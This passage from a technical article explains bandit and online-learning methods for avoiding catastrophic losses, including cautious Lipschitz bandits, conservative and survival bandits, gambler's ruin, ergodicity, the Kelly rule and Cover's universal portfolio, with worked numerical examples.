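For a million rounds, the radius is 13.8. With a single input feature, there are about 2,760 bins, each 0.01 wide.

The Lipschitz assumption ensures that the algorithm never commits where the expected loss exceeds $L(\ln T+\sqrt n\,w)$, which is about 13.8 ordinary losses for $L=1$. This limit holds in every round of every run, so it is closer to what a safety engineer would want than a bound on total regret. It loosens as the planned run gets longer, because Liaw and Plaut define catastrophic loss relative to $T$.

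Inside the ball, where committing can do only limited damage, the algorithm uses the optimism of UCB1. It commits in every bin it has not tried and continues until the data show that committing there is harmful. With $L=1$, noise of standard deviation 1 and the usual constant in the margin, the algorithm may commit 18 times in a bin whose average reward is −5 before it stops committing there.

### The two terms of the bound

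The expected regret is at most of order

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\,T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}\,(L+\sigma^2)\;+\;\bar\nu(\ln T)\,T,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\bar\nu(R)$ is the probability that an input lies at a distance of at least $R$.

The first term is the regret from learning inside the ball. If a bin's average reward is $-\mu$, proving that it is harmful takes about $1/\mu^2$ commitments, each adding $\mu$ to the regret, for a total of about $1/\mu$. Bins with $\mu$ below about $w$ are not worth proving harmful, and committing there adds at most about $w$ per round. Each remaining bin contributes at most about $1/w$, and the number of these bins is proportional to $1/w^n$. Narrower bins therefore reduce the regret from the first group, $wT$, and increase the regret from the second, $1/w^{n+1}$. The two are equal at $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$, where both are $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$.

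The second term counts the gains the learner misses by abstaining outside the ball. Its size depends on the tail of the input distribution. The table gives its value for a million rounds, leaving out constants.

| Tail $\bar\nu(R)$ | Second term | For $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-R^2}$ | $T e^{-(\ln T)^2}$ | practically zero |
| $e^{-R/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| $1/R^2$ | $T/(\ln T)^2$ | 5,200 |
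| $1/R$ | $T/\ln T$ | 72,000 |

The tail $1/R$ is heavy enough for the first theorem to apply, so a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The cautious learner's regret is barely sublinear. Over a million rounds, the learner abstains in about 7% of them, and reducing this to 1% would take about $10^{43}$ rounds. If the company knows that the tail is polynomial, it can use a larger ball of radius $T^c$ for some small $c$. With $c=1/4$, the radius for a million rounds is 31.6 and the learner abstains in about 3% of rounds, but the largest possible loss more than doubles.

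For realistic runs, the first term is the bigger problem. Always abstaining has a regret of at most $T$, since no round can gain more than 1. Ignoring constants, the first term stays above $T$ until about 24 million rounds even with a single feature and $L+\sigma^2=1$, and until about $10^{20}$ rounds with two features. With two features, a million rounds are spread over about 600,000 bins, so most bins get too few visits for the learner to find out anything about them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this dependence on dimension, which is standard for Lipschitz problems, and suggest that sharing data between neighbouring bins could improve the rate.

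The cautious algorithm did much better than this in Liaw and Plaut's simulations, which had one feature and up to 500,000 rounds. The inputs were normal or Cauchy, and the reward was either 1 or $1-|x|$. The algorithm did well in all four combinations, while a version of UCB1 for Lipschitz rewards did well in three but had very high regret with Cauchy inputs and the reward $1-|x|$. These were small tests on artificial data, and Liaw and Plaut present them only as illustrations.

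### Cliffs and unsafe fallbacks

The Lipschitz assumption rules out abrupt drops in reward, but power grids may have them. If the reward falls from 1 to −1,000,000 when demand rises by 0.01 units, $L$ is about 100 million. In a run of a million rounds, the limit on a single loss is then 1.4 billion, which is too high to protect against a blackout.

The algorithm also needs to know $L$, and overstating it is unsafe. The allowance $L\sqrt n\,w$ in step 3 grows with $L$, but the radius of the ball does not. With one feature and $L$ at 100 million, the allowance is 1,000,000, so the algorithm would never give up on a bin in which every commitment caused a blackout. Much narrower bins would solve this, but the learner would have far more to test. Liaw and Plaut list the unknown $L$ as a limitation and call for versions that adapt to it while remaining cautious.

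They also assume that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which a heat wave lasting several weeks would violate. Such a violation affects the regret bound but not the limit on any single loss, which depends only on how far from the origin the learner commits.

Abstaining has to be harmless everywhere. That is plausible for a line that the company can leave alone, but a surgical robot cannot safely stop in the middle of an operation. The algorithm also abstains mainly in unfamiliar conditions, where the fallback may be least reliable. With the $1/R$ tail, if one abstention in 10,000 led to a blackout, a million rounds would lead to about seven blackouts that the regret bound does not count.

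### Conservative bandits

An older line of work also gives the learner a safe fallback but keeps losses bounded. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. One arm is the current website, with a known mean reward $\mu_0$. At every point, the learner must have earned at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the current website would have earned.

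Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, tracks the slack in this constraint. With $\mu_0=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, each play of the default arm adds 0.05 to the slack, and a play with zero reward removes 0.45. The learner therefore plays the default arm nine times before it first tries another. Each round, it finds the arm that UCB would choose and calculates what the slack would be after playing it if the arms tried were as bad as the data allow. If the result is negative, it plays the default arm instead.

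With high probability, the constraint holds throughout and the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT}+\frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the price of safety. It doesn't grow with $T$ apart from the logarithms, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a price of this order. When an opponent chooses the rewards, the price in their bound rises to $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, and they leave open whether this is necessary.

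Later papers change the constraint. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the default depend on the situation, and *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) applies the constraint to each round instead of the running total. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for random rewards concerns the arms' means, so bad luck can still push actual revenue below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) addresses this by applying the constraint to the rewards the learner receives.

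The budget works because mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one experiment can use up only a small, known amount of it. If an untried arm could lose 1,000,000 in a single play, the learner would have to play the default arm about 20 million times before the budget allowed it to try that arm. If the loss had no limit, the learner could never try the arm.

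## How can small, bounded losses add up to ruin?

A learner can use up its budget through small losses alone. Suppose the electricity company opens a trading desk with 10 million euros. The desk gains or loses exactly one million a day, and the company closes it permanently if the money runs out. Because the desk can't lose more than one million in a day, the usual regret bounds apply with a small $M$, but it can still go broke.

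### The gambler's ruin formula

Let $p$ be the probability of a gain on any given day, independently of other days, and let $q$ be the probability that the desk's capital ever falls one million below its present level. To lose all 10 million, the desk has to go through ten such falls in a row, each with probability $q$. A desk with a budget of $B$ million therefore goes broke with probability $q^B$.

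To find $q$, consider the next day. With probability $1-p$ the desk loses, and the capital has fallen by one. With probability $p$ it gains, and the capital then has to fall twice. This gives

$$q=(1-p)+p\,q^2,$$

which has the solutions $q=1$ and $q=(1-p)/p$. If $p$ is above one half, the second is smaller, and it is the right one. The probability of a fall within $n$ days starts at zero for $n=0$, and applying the equation day by day raises it towards the smaller solution but never past it. So

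$$P(\text{ruin})=\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{B}\qquad\text{for }p>\tfrac12,$$

and ruin is certain for $p\le\frac12$. Days without a gain or a loss only slow the process down. If they occur, the formula uses the probability of a loss divided by the probability of a gain.

At $p=0.55$, the desk has a 13% chance of going broke if it starts with 10 million and a 0.004% chance if it starts with 50 million. At $p=0.51$, the chances are 67% and 14%. Ruin also tends to come early. With $p=0.55$ and 10 million, the desks that go broke last 100 days on average. The survivors build up a reserve that makes later ruin very unlikely.

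Ordinary regret does not register any of this if the desk has only one strategy, because the comparator goes broke with it.

### Bandits that stop when the money runs out

Perotto, Bourgais, da Silva and Vercouter put this stopping rule into a bandit problem in *Open Problem: Risk of Ruin in Multiarmed Bandits* (2019). They asked how to define regret for such a "survival bandit", whether known results for other bandits carry over, and which strategy is best. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, gave an answer for the following game:

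1. The learner starts with a budget $B$ and chooses among $K$ arms with random rewards between −1 and 1.
2. After each round, it adds the reward, which may be negative, to its budget.
3. The game ends after $T$ rounds, or as soon as the budget reaches zero.

One of Riou and colleagues' examples is a drug trial that an ethics committee stops if the patients' results become too bad. If $B$ exceeds $T$, ruin is impossible and the game is an ordinary bandit problem. They study the case where $B$ is small and $T$ is large. They also leave out the safe default arm of conservative bandits, because most of their intended applications lack one.

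A learner that goes broke ends with a total reward of about $-B$, however long the game was supposed to last. A learner that survives usually has a comfortable reserve after a fairly short time, and from then on it faces an almost ordinary bandit problem. For long games, this leads Riou and colleagues to an informal approximation:

$$\text{expected reward}\;\approx\;P(\text{survival})\times\text{expected reward without the stopping rule}.$$

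With $p=0.55$, the trading desk gains 0.1 a day on average while it survives. Its chance of survival is about 0.866, so its expected gain over a million days is about $0.866\times100{,}000=86{,}600$. A worse strategy that lowered the chance of survival by one percentage point would reduce the expected gain by about 1,000 over a million days and 10,000 over ten million. This expected loss is proportional to the number of days $T$, whereas the expected loss from ordinary exploration can grow as slowly as $\ln T$.

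### Every policy loses to some other policy

Riou and colleagues prove that for every policy there is a bandit problem on which some other policy earns more by an amount proportional to $T$. The proof uses only the first round. Suppose one of two arms gains 1 with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45, and each loses 1 otherwise. Any policy has an arm that it picks first with probability at most one half, and the proof makes that arm the better one.

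With a budget of 10, the policy then wins its first round with probability at most 0.5, instead of 0.55. Even if it plays the better arm from the second round onwards, its chance of ruin is at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^{9}+\frac12\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^{11}\approx13.7\%,$$

compared with 13.4% for a policy that plays the better arm from the start. The difference of 0.27 percentage points costs about 272 over a million rounds and 272,000 over a billion. In an ordinary bandit, starting with the worse arm half the time costs 0.1 on average, however long the game.

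The policy that wins this comparison would lose if we swapped the arms, so no policy can be best on all problems. Riou and colleagues therefore aim for Pareto optimality instead. A policy is Pareto-optimal if any other policy that beats it on one problem, by an amount proportional to $T$, does worse on another.

### Exploring too early

Most bandit algorithms explore heavily at the start and later rely on what they have learned. In a survival bandit this is the wrong order, because the learner tries the bad arms when it has the least money to absorb losses.

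Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, using simulations with a budget of 10 and ten arms whose chances of gaining 1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.55. Over 5,000 rounds, a player that always chose the best arm survived in 86% of runs, about as often as the formula predicts. UCB1 survived in 25%, no more often than a player that always chose the worst of the five profitable arms. Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with about the probability that it is the best given the data so far, survived in 36%.

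Regret can be split into an ordinary part, from playing inferior arms, and a part due to ruin. The second part is the learner's shortfall in survival probability, as a fraction of the best arm's survival probability. For UCB1 it is $(0.86-0.25)/0.86$, or 71%.

Perotto and colleagues also conclude that naive methods survive more often than those with optimal ordinary regret. Their figures support this only weakly, since three naive methods survived in 37%, 35% and 31% of runs, and three methods with optimal regret in 36%, 34% and 32%, though the naive methods had somewhat lower relative regret overall. None of the algorithms came close to the best arm's 86% survival rate, which a learner could match only by knowing that arm in advance.

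### A separate account for each arm

Riou and colleagues limit early exploration with a family of policies called EXPLOIT:

1. Divide the budget equally into $K$ accounts, one for each arm.
2. Enter every gain or loss in the account of the arm that produced it.
3. Play only arms whose accounts still hold money.

The learner goes broke only if every account runs out. With rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the probability of ruin is therefore the product of $K$ gambler's ruin formulas:

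$$p^{\text{EX}}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\min\left\{1,\;\frac{P(X_k=-1)}{P(X_k=1)}\right\}^{B/K}.$$

It doesn't matter how the learner chooses among the arms that still have money.

Their main experiment has three arms and a budget of 9. The first arm gains with probability 0.5 and loses with probability 0.4, for a mean of 0.1. The second gains with probability 0.1 and loses with probability 0.05, for a mean of 0.05. The third loses money on average. With 3 units for each arm, $p^{\text{EX}}=0.8^3\times0.5^3\times1=6.4\%$.

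The first arm is the most profitable, but the second is safer. A learner that knew how each arm pays out would start with the second, which has only a 0.2% chance of exhausting the budget, and switch to the first once it had enough money. Riou and colleagues call this an "exploitation-exploration-exploitation" dilemma.

EXPLOIT avoids ruin fairly well but can give up on a good arm forever. In this example, the first arm has a 51% chance of emptying its account if the learner keeps playing it. A policy called EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE remedies this. It uses UCB to choose among the arms with money left, and whenever the total budget passes $nB^2$, $2nB^2$, $3nB^2$ and so on, it divides a new, larger budget among all the arms. Riou and colleagues recommend $n=\ln T$, which is about 10 for 20,000 rounds, so the first new division comes when the budget passes 810. By then, exploration carries almost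 no risk of ruin. They prove that this policy is Pareto-optimal for rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and conjecture that the same holds for other rewards between −1 and 1.

To compare algorithms, they define survival regret as

$$\left(1-p^{\text{EX}}\right)\mu^*\,T-\text{expected reward},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's mean. The comparator is an imaginary policy that goes broke as often as EXPLOIT and otherwise earns the best arm's mean in every round. A learner can therefore have zero survival regret and still go broke in 6.4% of runs.

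Pareto optimality is an even weaker guarantee of safety. With the two arms from the earlier example and a budget of 10, if the better arm gets 9, 5 or 1 of the 10 units, the learner goes broke with probability 16%, 37% or 82%, respectively. Yet all three divisions are Pareto-optimal with respect to ruin, because a division that favours one arm has a lower probability of ruin on problems where that arm is the better one.

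### What the simulations found

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each algorithm went broke within 20,000 rounds, for four of the settings that Riou and colleagues simulated.

| Budget | Mean rewards of the three arms | UCB | Thompson sampling | EXPLOIT-UCB | EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE ($n=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1, 0.05, −0.2 | 10% | 30% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 0.04, 0.01, −0.1 | 57% | 75% | 40% | 52% |
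| 30 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.1 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.01, 0.002, −0.1 | 68% | 76% | 50% | 56% |

Thompson sampling went broke most often in every setting, though it had the lowest survival regret in the third, where ruin was unlikely. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE had the lowest survival regret in the first. Each setting had only 200 runs (500 for the last), so small differences such as 4.5% against 5.5% could easily be due to chance.

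In the second row, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE went broke in 52% of runs, but according to the proof its probability of ruin should be at most slightly above $p^{\text{EX}}$, which is 40.3%. The excess is more than three standard errors, so the program may have differed from the published description.

When the arms are barely profitable, even the cautious policies go broke about half the time. A learner with a small budget can do little about this, since it has no safe arm and cannot stop playing.

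In *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023) modify UCB1, which adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average reward. Their version takes a weighted average of the two and gives the margin a weight of only 0.21, so it explores less. They tested it on survival bandits with up to 128 arms and a budget of 10 units per arm. One arm gained with probability 0.55 and the rest with probability 0.45. The modified algorithm survived more often than UCB1, Thompson sampling and two other variants of UCB. The paper offers no theoretical analysis and does not compare the algorithm with Riou and colleagues' policies.

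A learner that knows its arms may also become cautious simply because it maximises its total reward. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) proves that under certain conditions, a rational agent with a small budget and a long time ahead chooses the action with the best chance of survival, whatever its reward. With a large enough budget, the same agent maximises expected reward and ignores the risk. The budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches, because it has fewer future earnings to protect. But this caution protects only the agent's own earnings. A trading desk due to close next month has little reason to avoid ruin, even if its bankruptcy would hurt its creditors.

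### A small chance of catastrophe in every round

The stopping rule so far depends on money, and ruin becomes less likely as the reserve grows, provided the stakes stay the same size. If the desk always bets a fixed fraction of its capital, gains and losses multiply and the formula no longer applies. But some dangers, such as a fire in the company's only control centre, can end the game however large the reserve is.

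Let $p_t$ be the probability of a catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The learner survives $T$ rounds with probability

$$S_T=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T).$$

Suppose the chance of ruin in round $t$ is $p_t=0.01/\sqrt t$. It starts at 1% and falls steadily, to one in 100,000 by the millionth round. Over a million rounds, the chances add up to about 20, an average of about 0.00002 per round, and this average goes to zero as the run gets longer. But the probability of surviving all million rounds is about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion.

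The million-round average is misleading because it mostly covers rounds that the learner never reaches. Half of all learners have had their catastrophe by about round 1,250, when the danger per round is still 14 times that average.

What matters is whether the sum of the $p_t$ stays finite. Since $1-x\le e^{-x}$ for every $x$,

$$S_T\;\le\;e^{-(p_1+p_2+\dots+p_T)}.$$

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero, and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

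Now suppose that the sum is finite and that no single $p_t$ equals 1. Then after some round $s$, the remaining chances add up to less than one half. The probability of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, so a learner that reaches round $s$ has a better than even chance of never having one after that. It reaches round $s$ with positive probability, because $S_s$ is a product of finitely many positive numbers. So the learner has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the summed chances are finite. The trading desk with $p=0.55$ meets this condition because the danger falls quickly enough as its reserve grows.

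| Danger in round $t$ | Sum over a million rounds | Chance of surviving a million rounds | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01/\sqrt t$ | 20 | 0.0000002% | 0 |
| $0.01/t$ | 0.14 | 87% | 0 |
| $0.01/t^2$ | 0.016 | 98% | 98% |

For a run of fixed length, the size of the sum matters more than whether it would be infinite if the run never ended. In the second row, the chance of survival takes about $10^{30}$ rounds to fall to one half, so the zero in the last column has no practical importance. By contrast, a danger of 50% in each of the first ten rounds and none afterwards has a finite sum of 5, but only about one learner in a thousand survives it.

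A guarantee that the average danger per round goes to zero is therefore far too weak. An average below one in 100 million is enough to keep the total chance of a catastrophe below 1% over a million rounds, and a much higher average would break that limit. A run ten times as long needs an average ten times smaller. By the rule of three, showing that a constant danger is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million trials without a catastrophe.

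Regret bounds usually control averages that fall much more slowly. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and the game continues afterward, the case in the first row of the table adds only about 20 to total regret over a million rounds. This added regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the same rate as a standard regret bound.

Even logarithmic regret can lead to ruin. Seldin's analysis allows UCB1 to play a clearly inferior arm up to about 225 times in 10,000 rounds. If each of those plays has a 1% chance of ending the game, a learner that makes all 225 has about a 10% chance of surviving. As the number of rounds $T$ increases, the number of plays grows like $\ln T$ and the probability of survival falls towards zero.

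Plaut and colleagues ask for subconstant regret, meaning regret that goes to zero. This would make the total chance of a catastrophe go to zero too, if the comparator never causes a catastrophe and each catastrophe adds at least 1 to the regret without later gains to offset it, because that chance then cannot exceed the expected regret. In their work on learning with a mentor, the objective is to maximise the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe.

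## What changes when losses multiply instead of adding up?

Suppose the trading desk stops betting one million a day and puts its entire capital into a single trade each day. A fair coin decides whether the capital rises by 50% or falls by 40%. This bet is the standard example in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014). It looks attractive because it multiplies the capital by $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$ a day on average. After 100 days, the expected capital is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, times the starting amount, which is 1.3 billion euros for a desk that starts with 10 million.

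But one gain and one loss together multiply the capital by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$. The median desk has 50 of each and ends up with roughly 52,000 euros, which is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its starting capital. Only 14% of desks finish with more than they started with. The mean is high because of a few very lucky desks. About one desk in 570 has at least 65 gains, and these desks hold more than nine tenths of all the money.

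### Ergodicity

Peters and Gell-Mann use a term from physics, ergodicity, to describe the gap between the many desks and the single desk. In their sense, a quantity is ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its average over a single long run converges to that value with probability one. The desk's capital is not ergodic, because its average over many desks grows by 5% a day, while the capital of any one desk shrinks in the long run by about 5% a day.

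The daily change in the logarithm of the capital does pass the test. Its expected value is

$$\tfrac12\ln1.5+\tfrac12\ln0.6\approx-0.053,$$

and by the law of large numbers, the average change over a long run converges to this number.

If the desk instead gained 5 million or lost 4 million a day regardless of its capital, the daily change in euros would be ergodic, with an average of half a million. The expected gain would then be a good guide to the long run, apart from the risk of early ruin described by the gambler's ruin formula. Peters and Gell-Mann quote a decision theory textbook that overlooks this difference and recommends repeating any bet with a favourable expected value many times, on the grounds that the player's money is bound to increase. This is false for the coin bet when the stakes grow and shrink with the player's wealth.

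A learner trained to maximise expected return can make the same mistake. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) trains PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a version of the coin bet. The learned policies lost less than staking everything would, but still ended with less than they started with. This is a toy problem, but the result is what one would expect from an algorithm that maximises the mean.

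### The Kelly rule

The desk can avoid the decline by keeping part of its capital out of the trade. If it stakes a fraction $f$ of its capital each day, its long-run growth rate is

$$g(f)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f).$$

The derivative is zero at the maximum, so $0.5/(1+0.5f)=0.4/(1-0.4f)$, which gives $f=0.25$. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* shows more generally that the best stake in a bet with two equally likely outcomes is the expected gain divided by the product of the possible loss and the possible gain, here $0.05/(0.4\times0.5)=0.25$.

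With a 25% stake, one gain and one loss together multiply the capital by $1.125\times0.9=1.0125$, so the median desk has 1.86 times its starting capital after 100 days. At a 50% stake the growth rate is zero. Above 50%, the median desk's capital shrinks over time, although expected capital keeps rising with the stake.

John Kelly proposed maximising the growth rate in 1956, using the example of a gambler at a racecourse. As *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes his reasoning, a gambler who maximises expected wealth puts everything on one horse in every race, and loses everything the first time the chosen horse doesn't win.

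The Kelly rule is still risky over any fixed period. After 100 days, the desk has a 31% chance of being below its starting capital. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an average return of 1.14 per unit staked. In 1,000 runs that started with 1,000 units, the median Kelly bettor finished with 17,269, but the unluckiest finished with 18. Bettors who staked half as much finished with a median of 8,043 and a minimum of 145.

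### Total loss is infinite on the logarithmic scale

If a day multiplies the desk's capital by $r$, we can define that day's loss as $-\ln r$, so that losses over many days add up again. Losing half the capital is then a loss of 0.69, losing 99% is a loss of 4.6, and losing 99.9999% is a loss of 13.8. Losing everything is an infinite loss, because no later gain can multiply zero into a positive amount.

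In the earlier examples, the company had to decide how many ordinary errors one blackout was worth. The desk doesn't have to make a similar decision about ruin, because staking its whole capital on a bet with any chance of total loss makes its expected logarithmic loss infinite, however large the possible gains. By contrast, *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* notes that a bettor who wants to maximize expected capital should "bet it all".

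The loss is infinite only if the desk loses all its capital, though. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.999999 and otherwise loses it, the Kelly stake is the difference between the two probabilities, or 99.9998% of the capital. A desk that follows the rule can never lose its last euro on this bet, but if it starts with 10 million euros and loses, it keeps only 20. Ziemba adds that a Kelly bettor can go bankrupt if it bets with borrowed money. The logarithm also measures only the desk's own capital, so a trade that harms other people without costing the desk anything counts as no loss.

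### A regret bound that survives infinite losses

Although unbounded losses made the bound for Hedge useless, infinite losses are no worse when the loss is logarithmic. Suppose that every morning each of the company's ten models outputs a probability of a blackout that day. A model's loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it assigned to what then happened. A model that assigns probability zero to a blackout has an infinite loss if one occurs.

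The company can blend the models by Bayes' rule:

1. Give each of the $N$ models a weight of $1/N$.
2. Announce the weighted average of their probabilities.
3. After the outcome, multiply each weight by the probability that the model gave to that outcome, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

This is Hedge with a learning rate of 1, except that the learner blends the models instead of drawing one of them.

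The proof is short. Let $P_i(t)$ be the product of the probabilities that model $i$ gave to the first $t$ outcomes, so that its total loss is $-\ln P_i(t)$. Let $A_t$ be the average of these products over all $N$ models, with $A_0=1$. The weight of model $i$ before round $t$ is proportional to $P_i(t-1)$, so the blended forecast gives the next outcome a probability of $A_t/A_{t-1}$. Multiplying these ratios over all rounds leaves only $A_T$. An average of $N$ non-negative numbers is at least $1/N$ times the largest of them, which gives

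$$-\ln A_T\;\le\;-\ln\left(\frac{\max_i P_i(T)}{N}\right)=L^*+\ln N,$$

where $L^*$ is the best model's total loss.

For ten models, regret is therefore at most 2.3, regardless of the number of rounds or the size of the losses. For example, nine models might call a blackout impossible while the tenth gives it a probability of 1/1,000. If the blackout happens on the first day, the nine models have infinite losses and the tenth loses 6.9. The blended forecast gave the blackout a probability of 1/10,000, so it loses 9.2, which is 2.3 more than the tenth model and equals the bound.

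Orabona proves a more general version for any loss $\ell$ where $e^{-\alpha\ell}$ is concave for some positive $\alpha$, and explicitly allows infinite losses. The starting weights may also differ. Under the logarithmic loss, regret against a model that starts with weight $w$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is about 13.8 even for a model with a starting weight of one in a million.

Under ordinary linear losses, a single spike in loss on the last day can cause large regret for any algorithm. This doesn't happen under the logarithmic loss, because an equal blend of two models gives the outcome at least half the probability that the better model gave it. The blend's loss therefore exceeds the better model's by at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however wrong the other model was.

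Blending is essential because a learner that had to draw one of the ten models and announce its forecast would have a 90% chance of an infinite loss in the example. Blending is possible when combining forecasts or dividing money, but not when deciding whether to operate on a patient.

### Cover's universal portfolio

In 1991 Thomas Cover used the fact that money is easy to divide to get a similar guarantee for investors. Each day an investor spreads their wealth over $d$ assets, and each price then changes by a non-negative factor, possibly zero. The comparator is the best constantly rebalanced portfolio, which trades every morning to restore the same percentages. In Orabona's example, the price of one stock never changes, while the other halves and doubles on alternate days. Someone who buys both and holds them gains nothing over any even number of days, but someone who rebalances to half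 and half every morning gains 12.5% every two days.

The Kelly rule for the coin bet is also a constantly rebalanced portfolio, with 25% in the trade and 75% in cash. Unlike Kelly's gambler, Cover's investor doesn't know the odds and has no guarantee that the prices are random.

Its strategy divides the starting capital equally among imaginary funds, one for every possible constantly rebalanced portfolio. The funds never exchange money, so the successful ones come to hold more of the total. The investor's wealth is always the average of what the portfolios would be worth if each had started with all the capital. In practice, the investor makes one trade a day that combines the trades of all the funds.

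With infinitely many funds, the best one holds a vanishingly small share, so the proof has to use the funds close to it as well:

1. Let $u$ be the best portfolio in hindsight, and consider the portfolios that put $T/(T+1)$ of their wealth into $u$ and the rest into anything else.
2. Each of these earns at least $T/(T+1)$ times as much as $u$ every day, because the rest can't have a negative value.
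3. Over $T$ days, each therefore keeps at least $(T/(T+1))^T$ of the wealth of $u$, which is more than $1/e$, or 37%.
4. These portfolios make up a share of $1/(T+1)^{d-1}$ of all portfolios.

The investor ends with at least the wealth of $u$ multiplied by these two fractions. Orabona gives a sharper proof that, with two assets, the investor ends with at least $1/(T+1)$ of the best portfolio's wealth. The regret is the logarithm of the ratio of the best portfolio's wealth to the investor's, so it is at most $\ln(T+1)$, or about 9.2 for 10,000 days.

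Standard methods do much worse on this problem. A version of Hedge for portfolios has a regret bound of $\frac Cc\sqrt{2T\ln d}$ if every asset's daily price factor lies between $c$ and $C$. If an asset can at most double in a day but can lose 99.9% of its value, the bound is about 235,000. If it can lose everything, the formula gives no finite bound. Cover's guarantee already allows for such losses, because its worst cases are markets in which all assets but one become worthless every day.

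In the coin bet with 50 gains and 50 losses, the best constant portfolio ends with 1.86 times its starting capital and the universal portfolio with 0.91 times, while the guaranteed minimum is only 0.018 times. The universal portfolio ends with less than the best constant portfolio because the investor doesn't know the right stake in advance. After 10,000 days with equal numbers of gains and losses, it would have about one eighteenth of the best constant portfolio's wealth, but its daily growth rate would be only 0.03 percentage points lower.

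### A guaranteed share of what is left

A small regret in log wealth can mean a large shortfall in money. Giving more starting capital to funds that hold mostly one asset improves the regret bound for two assets to $\frac12\ln(\pi(T+1))$, the version used in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026). Over 10,000 days, this bound is 5.2, so the investor is guaranteed at least 1/177 of the best portfolio's wealth. For ten assets, Orabona's corresponding bound is 38.8, and the guaranteed share falls to about one part in 70 quadrillion.

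If cash is one of the two assets, the best constant portfolio can't end below its starting capital. A desk with 10 million euros is then guaranteed to have at least 56,000 left after 10,000 days. This rules out total ruin, which most of the bounds discussed so far can't do, but the desk could still lose more than 99% of its money.

Without a safe asset, there is no floor. If every asset loses 99.9% on the same day, every constant portfolio loses 99.9% and so does the universal one, so the regret doesn't change. If all assets become worthless, both logarithms of wealth are minus infinity and the regret is undefined.

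The comparator is a single portfolio held for the whole period, which may be a poor choice if the market changes. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Cover's approach to comparators that change over time. It shows that the logarithmic loss generally no longer has the advantage that makes regret grow so slowly against a fixed portfolio. One of the paper's faster rates requires bounded gradients, so a boundedness assumption returns in this harder problem.

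### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters thinks that the coin bet has much larger consequences. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he criticises expected utility theory for an "indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". This theory, the standard account of choice under risk, assigns a utility to each amount of money and ranks gambles by their average utility. Peters and Gell-Mann object that individuals live through one sequence of events and can't share money with copies of themselves in other possible worlds. They argue that people should maximise the growth of their wealth over time, and that the way wealth changes determines which quantity to average. This approach is now called ergodicity economics.

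The mathematics is little disputed. When wealth multiplies, maximising its long-run growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed as a utility function in the eighteenth century. Peters acknowledges this equivalence in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011). In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou generalise it by showing that maximising long-run growth and maximising expected utility predict the same behaviour if a person's utility function matches the transformation of wealth that makes its changes ergodic. It is also a theorem that in a long series of independent bets, the Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than anyone with an essentially different strategy.

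Paul Samuelson had denied decades earlier that this theorem tells people what to want. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he argued that being virtually certain to end up richer does not make a strategy optimal, and gave power functions of wealth as counterexamples. One such function is $-1/W$, the utility of someone who cares a great deal about avoiding very low wealth $W$. If this person stakes 25% on the coin bet, each round multiplies the expected value of $1/W$ by

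$$\frac12\left(\frac1{1.125}+\frac1{0.9}\right)=1.$$

To this person, betting the Kelly stake for a million rounds is worth exactly as much as never betting, because the rare bad runs cancel out all the good ones. Their best stake is about 12.5%, regardless of the number of rounds.

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson accepted that a Kelly bettor would "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he preferred to follow his own taste for risk. In Ross's (1999) summary, Samuelson argued that convergence in probability is too weak to support a strong conclusion about behaviour. Ziemba, who defends the Kelly rule, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct.

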